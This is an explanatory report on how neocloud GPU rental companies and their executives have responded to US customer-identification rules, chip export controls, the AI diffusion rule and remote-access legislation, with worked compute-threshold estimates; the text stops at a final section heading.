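# What neocloud executives say about customer screening, export controls and AI safety

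## What is a neocloud, and why does it matter what its leaders think?

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI work. GPUs (graphics processing units) are chips that do many calculations at once, so they suit both training AI models and running finished models for users, which is called inference. CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius and Together AI are among the best-known neoclouds.

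Many leading AI developers train or run their models on neocloud machines. Since 2023, researchers and governments have therefore proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are, report very large training runs and keep export-controlled chips away from certain users. Neocloud executives would have to carry out these rules. They know better than most outsiders how much of its customers' work a provider can see, but they also have a financial interest in what the rules require.

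### What a neocloud sells, and who pays for it

Training a large model takes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, joined by fast networking so that they work as one machine. A neocloud buys the chips, secures a building and electricity, keeps the cluster running, and charges customers by the GPU-hour or under a multi-year contract. Most of this business is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent computing, storage and networking to run their own software.

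Hyperscalers, the largest general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also rent out GPUs, alongside other services such as databases and office software. In *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, CoreWeave's chief executive argued that general-purpose clouds were not designed for the scale of parallel computation that AI needs. But he had a commercial interest in that claim, and Google trains its own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in its own data centres.

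The financial difference is easier to verify. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash (the newsletter Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Neoclouds build with money from lenders and, increasingly, from their own customers. CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, about 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue. The company expected about $9 billion more in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Intrator told analysts that most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027 will come from such prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings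 beat*).

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, does more than supply these companies. Intrator's letter names four generations of chips, from Ampere to Rubin, all of them Nvidia's, and presents early access to new Nvidia systems as one of CoreWeave's strengths. Lambda's largest contract is with the AI developer Anthropic, which agreed in August 2026 to pay it $35 billion over six years, according to an AFP story, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. It will also lease the Texas data centre used for the contract from its builder, Hut 8, and Lambda will pay Nvidia for access. Nvidia publicly opposed the diffusion rule of January 2025, which required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips. A neocloud executive who spoke up for tighter controls could therefore be contradicting their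 company's supplier, shareholder and landlord.

Neoclouds depend just as heavily on a few customers. Lambda's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元*, 2026). The Anthropic contract accounts for all of that increase and about 70% of the total. Lambda has to buy the GPUs first and collects the rent over years, so it borrows against the customer's commitment. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised the arranging banks, described a $926 million loan to Lambda for GPUs that a single customer with an investment-grade credit rating had committed to use. That customer is apparently Microsoft, because *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of about $1 billion in debt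 for chips that Microsoft will lease. Hyperscalers therefore compete with neoclouds and are also some of their biggest customers.

### Five companies and their leaders

CoreWeave, of Livingston, New Jersey, is the largest of the five by published revenue. It expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026 and had a backlog of $132.5 billion in September. Michael Intrator, a co-founder and the company's chairman and chief executive, wrote in the 2025 letter that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave's cloud. He did not name them or explain the ranking, and "rely on" could mean anything from using CoreWeave for a main training cluster to having a small contract with it. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to its IPO prospectus, and OpenAI and Meta signed contracts worth billions in 2025. Intrator reported that the largest customer's share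 of the backlog fell from 85% to no more than 35% during 2025.

Lambda, of San Jose, California, announced in May that Michel Combes, who formerly ran the telecoms companies Sprint and Alcatel-Lucent, would replace its co-founder Stephen Balaban as chief executive (Lambda, 2026). Balaban became chief technology officer. The company expected revenue of more than $1.5 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026). Its customers include Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as tens of thousands of smaller customers, some of them individual researchers.

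Crusoe, of San Francisco, rents out GPUs and develops data centres for others. Its chief executive is Chase Lochmiller (TechSpot, *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck*, September 2026). Crusoe is private, so we have to judge its size by investors' valuations instead of revenue. In September it raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion (Dina, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*, 2026). One of the lead investors was Mubadala Capital, an arm of an Abu Dhabi state fund. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are customers, and the trading firm Jane Street has signed a five-year contract worth $13 billion, according to *Le développeur de centres de données Crusoe*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

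Nebius is based in Amsterdam and led by Arkady Volozh, who co-founded the Russian search company Yandex. It grew out of the international businesses that Yandex's Dutch parent kept when it sold its Russian operations in 2024. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $981 million, nearly seven times the figure a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Microsoft and Meta each signed multibillion-dollar contracts with Nebius in 2025.

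Together AI, a San Francisco company led by its co-founder and chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, differs from the others in that it rents out clusters and also runs openly available models for customers who pay by use. In February 2025 it raised $305 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion and reported more than 450,000 registered developers, with Salesforce and Zoom among its business customers.

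These differences should affect what the executives say. Lambda hardly needs a new procedure to identify a customer as well known as Anthropic. Identity checks would mainly burden self-service accounts, which anyone with a payment card can open in minutes and which matter far more to Together AI than to CoreWeave. A company that plans data centres abroad, or has a Gulf state fund among its owners, has more to lose from chip export licensing than one that builds mainly in the United States.

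### Why clouds look like a checkpoint

Compute governance means using control over, or knowledge of, computing hardware to govern how people develop and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, makes the fullest general case for it. Computing power is a physical good, whereas the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hard to trace. Large clusters are detectable because they occupy buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Sellers can also refuse buyers, regulators can count chips, and only a handful of companies make those chips.

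Rough arithmetic shows how much a provider could learn from its own invoices. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10^26 remains a common reference point.) Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format long standard for training. In practice a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. So:

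10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours.

That is about 29,000 GPUs running nonstop for 100 days, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Any provider would notice such a customer. A provider can also use billing records to rule customers out, without looking at their code or data. Even at the chip's full theoretical speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million H100-hours in the 16-bit format, so a customer who bought fewer cannot have reached the threshold on that provider's machines in that format. An 8-bit format that some developers use roughly doubles the speed and halves the figure.

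Egan and Heim turned the idea into a proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Banks have long had a duty to know their customer (KYC), which means establishing and recording who someone is before serving them. Egan and Heim proposed a similar duty for providers of computing power, which would apply above a threshold that the government would adjust as the technology changed. Providers would have to keep records and report high-risk customers. They thought this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a provider can limit how much computing a customer rents and cut off access at any time. The scheme would also narrow a gap in export controls, which restricted the shipment of chips but left remote access, the use of a chip over the internet, largely unrestricted.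 BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers those controls, proposed a customer rule for US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers in January 2024.

Heim and colleagues went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gave providers four roles: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers report about their activities, and enforcing rules against violators. They argued that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much computing a workload used and whether it was training or inference. The later roles are much more demanding for a company than the earlier ones. Recording a customer's name and GPU-hours adds little to ordinary billing, but verification means judging what the customer is doing, and enforcement means refusing revenue that the company may already have pledged to its lenders.

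There are serious objections to relying on checks when customers rent computing power. Google and others train on hardware they own, so these checks would miss them unless the law treated them as their own providers. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see the total. Subletting can also hide who is using the hardware. When Microsoft leases Lambda's GPUs, Lambda can identify Microsoft but not necessarily the people whose work Microsoft runs on them.

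The threshold may also be a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Soon afterwards, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained a model competitive with leading American ones in about 2.8 million GPU-hours. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American threshold. A lower threshold would catch such runs, but it would also cover many more ordinary customers.

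This weakens the claim that clouds could serve as the main checkpoint, but it doesn't defeat the case for record keeping, which costs little where the customers are few and large. Neocloud executives could give useful evidence on how much a provider can tell about a customer's work and what checking would cost.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Executives' views reach the public by several routes, and the routes deserve different amounts of trust.

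Testimony to Congress carries the speaker's name, and a witness who knowingly lies to a committee risks prosecution. Testimony is therefore good evidence of the position a company is willing to defend in front of lawmakers. But staff usually prepare the opening statement and committee members choose the questions, so a subject may not come up.

Comments on a proposed rule are often the most precise source, because the writer has to say which provision is wrong and what should replace it. They are also advocacy, and a company has an incentive to overstate its compliance costs. Many comments come from trade associations. These show what the members could agree to send, or at least did not block, so attributing them to any one chief executive would be a mistake.

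The factual disclosures in securities filings, such as a customer's share of revenue, are strong evidence because investors can sue over material misstatements. Lawyers draft the risk factors to protect the company by listing whatever might go wrong. A warning that export controls could harm the business therefore shows that the lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but not that the chief executive opposes export controls. Shareholder letters like Intrator's are closer to advertising, although securities law also applies to them.

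Lobbying reports contain even less information. US law requires organisations that lobby above a certain level to disclose each quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised and which parts of the government they contacted, but not which side they took. An entry reading "export controls" could mean the organisation asked for stricter, looser or merely clearer rules.

Interviews and podcasts come closest to showing what an executive thinks, particularly when a question is unexpected. But speakers risk little by what they say there, and a remark to a friendly host may not be company policy. Earnings calls fall somewhere in between. Executives answer live questions, but with lawyers close by, and analysts mostly ask about debt and delivery dates.

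The date of a statement also matters. Anything Stephen Balaban said as Lambda's chief executive before May 2026 remains his view and was the company's position at the time, but Combes is not bound by it.

A missing statement is not evidence of a view. An executive who has never spoken publicly about customer checks may oppose them, support them, leave the matter to a trade association or never have been asked. Combes has been in the job only a few months and may plausibly not have been asked yet.

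## What have they said about checking who their customers are?

We found no statement about the US customer rule by the head of CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius or Together AI. We searched news stories but not docket DOC-2021-0007, which holds the comments that companies and associations filed on the rule, so one of the five companies may have given its view there. At least one trade association objected to the rule in enough detail that its objections can be tested against a neocloud's business.

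### What the customer rule would require

The rule is based on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose regulations under which US IaaS providers would verify the identity of foreign customers. It was a response to hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the requirements of both orders in one proposed rule.

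Each provider would have to write and run a customer identification programme. The provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and use them to work out which customers were foreign. It would then verify the identity of those customers and of their foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers could choose their own methods as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify the programme to the Commerce Department every year.

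A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a similar programme. If it had evidence that a reseller was not running one, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. US resellers would count as providers themselves, which would partly solve the subletting problem. If Microsoft resold computing power that it leased from Lambda, for example, Microsoft would have to identify its own foreign customers.

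The AI provision is the closest to compute governance. A provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty to report by choosing not to find out. The proposal set no threshold in FLOP and left the technical conditions for the department to publish later. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

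The rule would have applied unevenly to the five companies. Large customers such as Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, so their training runs would never have triggered a report. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would also have been exempt. Nebius has a Dutch parent, but any US subsidiary it used to rent out GPUs would presumably have counted as a US provider. The rule would have covered Together AI's clusters but probably not its pay-per-use access to ready-made models, because the definition of IaaS requires that customers can run their own software.

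### Where the rule stands now

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the basis for the AI training reports and the reseller duties but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish the customer identification part, but the rest would need a new legal basis.

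It has apparently done neither. A third-party tracker of federal rules lists the Bureau of Industry and Security proposal but no matching final rule. That is weak evidence by itself, but there is also no sign that providers are complying with a final rule. Neoclouds that check their foreign customers today do so for other reasons, such as sanctions law, credit risk or the newer remote access rule described below.

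### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association known as the i2Coalition, made the fullest objection and asked the department to withdraw the rule. It describes its members as cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. That description does not link CoreWeave or the other four to the coalition's views.

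Much of the coalition's comment concerns the rule's scope. The proposal defined IaaS as a service on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", and the coalition argued that this could cover blog hosting and cloud storage. The department had estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, but the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000. This is a good argument for narrowing the definition, but it doesn't help a neocloud much, since renting out a GPU cluster is IaaS on any reading.

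A second complaint was that the rule would in practice require providers to verify everyone. This one does apply to neoclouds with self-service accounts. The department said providers need not verify American customers but, as the coalition replied, a provider can't be confident that someone is American without checking.

The two sides were also far apart on cost. The coalition said the department assumed that one identity review would take 20 minutes and cost $39, whereas a 2022 survey of global banks put the cost at $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software to banks, and a bank's review of a corporate client involves much more than the proposal asked for. Even $4,500 would be trivial beside a multibillion-dollar contract, but Together AI has 450,000 registered developers, and reviewing all of them would cost about $18 million at $39 each or about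 $2 billion at $4,500. Both totals far overstate the likely cost, because many of those developers are American or only use ready-made models.

The coalition's argument about effectiveness relies on the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a body of industry executives that concluded in 2023 that identity checks of this kind were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. That may well be right about attackers who need a cheap server for a few days, but it has little bearing on customers that want tens of thousands of GPUs for months, because they have to negotiate a contract and usually have to satisfy the provider's lenders too.

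The department had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that commenters generally supported verifying customers, although most expected it to be a burden and some doubted it would work. Some of the support came from outside the cloud business, including from the Motion Picture Association, which wanted a broad definition of IaaS.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a middle position. Its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* advised the government to proceed with only customer identification for now, and to refine it with providers so that it verified identities without costing too much. Before asking for reports on AI training, the comment said, BIS would have to determine which models had capabilities that mattered for cyberattacks. This advice still looks sensible, because identification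 is the better-defined task and, since the repeal of Biden's order, the only part still required by an executive order.

### What a provider could see of a 91-day training run

The i2Coalition's most important claim for AI governance is that providers have no means of monitoring customers' workloads, and so cannot know when a customer is training an AI model. CoreWeave's own figures make it possible to test this. Intrator's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 mentions a cluster of 32,000 GPUs and typical utilisation of 35–45% of the chips' theoretical speed. Suppose that the GPUs are H100s, at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and that utilisation is 40%:

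32,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 1.27 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (1.27 × 10^19) = 7.9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 91 days.

At 35% utilisation the run would take 104 days, and at 45% it would take 81.

The provider would know a lot about this run without reading any of the customer's data. It has billing records and a contract that specifies the length of the rental and the network that joins the GPUs. During the run it can measure electricity use, heat and the volume of network traffic, and its engineers have to replace chips that fail. Training a single large model keeps thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between the machines and comparatively little to the outside world. With inference for the public, requests arrive constantly from the internet, and demand rises and falls with users' waking hours.

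None of these signs is conclusive. A customer might train several smaller models on the cluster one after another, which could look much like one long run from outside. The provider would also struggle to tell what the model was learning, or whether it would be good at finding software flaws. The i2Coalition is right on that last point, which matters because the proposed reporting duty depended on a model's potential capabilities. But its broader claim, that providers cannot know when a customer is training any AI model, is too strong for a cluster of this size.

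As a fallback, the coalition asked that providers be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its models. This could work reasonably well for very large rentals. The provider would know from the size of the contract when to ask, the customer would be responsible for saying what it was training, and the provider could check the answer against the GPU-hours billed. The scheme would be weaker for smaller runs. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for its V3 model, which would take less than four days on the same 32,000-GPU cluster.

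### The remote access rule of November 2026

The government has since turned to export controls as a different approach to customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap this left for remote access. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

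The rule requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It does not treat the rental itself as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control also applies if a data centre begins serving such customers after the chips arrive. Tang reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), that overseas data centres serving these companies must identify their end users.

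"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than the frontier developers that Biden's reporting threshold was meant to cover.

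It also avoids the monitoring problem, because a provider has to know how much computing power it supplies and where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but not whether the customer is training a model or what the model can do. Ownership can be hard to trace, but banks and exporters already trace it. For a company with several sites, adding up capacity may be harder, since the threshold applies across "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole.

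Cloud contracts commonly require customers to promise that they are not under sanctions or in an embargoed country. This promise helps an honest provider but is unlikely to protect a provider that has good reason to doubt it.

Of the five companies, the rule should matter most to those with data centres outside the United States, such as Nebius and CoreWeave. A news search found no reaction from either. Companies may still respond, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving the restricted customers above the threshold have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

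BIS had already begun requiring customer checks through chip licences. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January requires applicants for certain licences to show that the company receiving the chips will screen for unauthorised remote users. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself, including the power to require licences and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security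 Act* (2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in February the *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to act. In mid-November Tang still described the bill only as having passed the House. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless the Senate passes it.

The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A neocloud would have reason to care, because a definition that left out some ways of renting GPUs would put companies with similar products under different rules. Latham & Watkins has advised cloud providers to work out how the current rules apply to them and what the bill would change.

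A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced it in June, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would cost a neocloud little, but a provider that reports a paying customer may lose that customer's revenue while a less careful competitor keeps its own. The companies with the most to report would therefore have the weakest incentive to report.

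## What have they said about chip export controls and the diffusion rule?

Michael Intrator of CoreWeave told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that he accepted chip export controls that protect national security, but he complained about how the government had made the diffusion rule. He also warned that if American companies left a gap abroad, other technology would fill it. The witnesses took little risk in criticising the rule, because the Trump administration's plan to rescind it had been reported the day before.

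### What the diffusion rule would have done

Before 2025, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, extended that requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would probably be refused. All other countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap on how many chips they could buy.

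The diffusion rule capped each middle-tier country at about 50,000 H100s or their equivalent, and orders of up to about 1,700 did not count towards the cap, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, while 1,700 would take nearly five years. So a middle-tier country could still have trained a very large model if it put all its chips in one cluster, but it would have struggled to train several or to serve them to many users.

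Cloud companies with headquarters in the top tier could avoid the country caps by obtaining a general authorisation, which required their data centres to meet conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and staff. Authorised companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. CoreWeave (2025) told the Senate that it had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. With this authorisation, it could have placed roughly 62,000 of them in middle-tier countries, with up to 17,500 in any one country.

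The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to most countries outside the top tier. A neocloud's customers might therefore have needed permission to run their best models in its data centres in those countries.

### What replaced it

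Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed some of the options, ranging from a stricter worldwide system without tiers to targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots.

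Replacing the diffusion rule took 18 months. The old rule stayed on the books in the meantime (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, early 2026), which left companies unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country need a licence for advanced chips, as they have since 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

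The government also made individual deals. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. These chips are more than twice as fast as an H100, so either purchase would have exceeded the diffusion rule's standard cap for a whole country.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200, a faster successor to the H100, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect through case-by-case review of such sales. Exporters must certify that the sales will not leave American customers short of chips. According to The Information, as cited in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pushed staff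 to approve H200 exports to China, sometimes over the objections of other agencies.

BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. In the same document, it created the remote access control described above and added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Morrison Foerster explain that companies with US headquarters can qualify for an exclusion from the five-country requirement, but the exporter has to report the shipments.

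A scandal at Nvidia partly explains the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and his departure heightened concern that Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. By 24 November Congress was scrutinising Huang's return to Nvidia, according to Deutscher's *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (2026).

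### What CoreWeave asked for in writing

CoreWeave's written statement to the Senate runs to 14 pages, most of them about the company, electricity and permits. It does not mention the diffusion rule by name. It says that poorly calibrated controls can encourage AI development outside the United States and let competitors fill the void, and it asks the government to consider three things:

- Controls should focus on technologies, entities and nations that pose "genuine and demonstrable threats to national security".
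- The government should weigh the harm to American companies' ability to compete, including the risk that other countries retaliate or that investors hold back.
- The United States should coordinate with allies, so that controls work and the world market does not split.

These requests are moderate, and few supporters of export controls would reject the last two. The first is harder to apply. Smugglers set up new companies when the government identifies old ones, so a regulator who waits for a demonstrable threat may act only after the chips have gone. The diffusion rule was meant to avoid this by limiting quantities in advance, but it also restricted many buyers who posed no obvious threat, in Switzerland or Portugal for example.

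The statement also includes a request for predictable policy, and lists changes in export controls among the uncertainties that affect how fast companies build. Predictability can conflict with precise targeting, because a list of suspect buyers has to change often to be useful, while a cap fixed for several years is crude but easy to plan around.

The November 2026 rule meets some of CoreWeave's own standards but not others. It is better targeted, because it covers five countries and customers linked to embargoed countries instead of most of the world, and its exclusion for American companies protects their ability to compete. But China has threatened countermeasures, the kind of retaliation the statement warned about, and two of the five countries, Singapore and Thailand, are close security partners of the United States.

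### What Intrator said when senators questioned him

Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested to Intrator that if a country such as Malaysia certified that none of its chips were being diverted to China, the United States would also want American companies to have access. Intrator replied that the world wants to build and use AI and that "nature abhors a vacuum", so other technology would fill the gap if the United States did not step in. He added that something "sub-optimal" was better than nothing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). He seems to have meant that a country without access to American technology would accept something worse.

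Cantwell then proposed a "Tech NATO", in which the five most technologically advanced democracies would tell others which suppliers to trust. Intrator called this an excellent objective but expected that countries outside the group would still want AI and would use whatever they could get. He did not say who would supply them, or how soon.

Later Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked all four witnesses what should replace the diffusion rule. Intrator said that "national security is paramount" and that regulators and companies could work out a framework once they had addressed national security. He complained that the rule had not let companies participate fully enough to expect the best outcome, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He did not criticise a particular tier, cap or security condition.

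The complaint has some merit. BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which means it asked for public comments only after settling the text. When Intrator spoke, companies still had a week to comment, but they would have been asking BIS to change a finished rule. The same objection applies to the November 2026 rule, because it was also an interim final rule and took effect the day it was published.

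The other witnesses also accepted some limits, and two were more specific than Intrator. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted to keep training its models in the United States but build inference data centres with partners abroad. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted to scrap the caps on middle-tier countries and keep the security conditions. Under his plan, even the most advanced GPUs could go to a trusted provider's data centre if the provider guarded against diversion, kept the Chinese military out and prevented uses such as designing a biological weapon. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, asked for simple rules.

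Smith's answer would give cloud companies the most work, because someone would have to check who was using the chips and for what. Intrator neither endorsed nor rejected such checks, so his answer is weak evidence of what he would accept in a replacement rule, except that he was not asking for unrestricted exports.

### Would other technology fill the vacuum?

The vacuum argument depends on another country having enough good chips to sell, and in May 2025 none outside the United States did. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce at most 200,000 of them that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. CoreWeave alone was running more GPUs than that at the end of 2024.

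Chinese buyers were still short of computing power in late 2026. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million on the black market, and supply was running short through both of China's main routes to Nvidia computing, which were renting abroad and buying cards that comply with the controls. Companies that pay such prices evidently can't get enough of what they want from domestic suppliers, so those suppliers probably couldn't also equip large data centres in Brazil or Malaysia.

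This evidence has limits. Some of the premium probably exists because developers have written their software for Nvidia chips, so a shortage of Nvidia's products does not prove an equal shortage of all chips. A Chinese supplier might also sell abroad at a loss to win influence. Chip factories take years to build, so today's shortage is weak evidence of what supply will be in the 2030s. Controls may even help Chinese chipmakers expand faster by guaranteeing them a home market, but that effect comes mainly from restricting sales to China itself, and Intrator was talking about other countries.

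The hearing also touched on DeepSeek, whose models had shaken financial markets a few months earlier. Intrator said it showed the public that China was "very much a formidable competitor" in AI. That is true of Chinese models, but it doesn't show that Chinese chips could replace American ones, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American controls. Selling a country American hardware also doesn't determine whose AI it will use, since a data centre in Malaysia can run DeepSeek's models on Nvidia chips.

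Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion from Intrator. In an April 2025 comment, it supported the diffusion rule and asked the government to tighten part of it by lowering the exemption for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with the US government. This partly answers the vacuum argument, because a country that wanted American chips badly enough would have a way to get them. Anthropic has its own interests here, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself.

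The diffusion rule left less of a vacuum than Intrator's remark suggests. A company like CoreWeave could have built in middle-tier countries under the general authorisation. CoreWeave had announced European sites in Britain, Norway, Sweden and Spain, which were all in the top tier. The argument is stronger against the caps on local buyers, because a government that wants its own national cluster may not accept an American company's data centre as a substitute, and might turn to a Chinese supplier once one has chips to spare.

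### Do neoclouds want the same rules as Nvidia?

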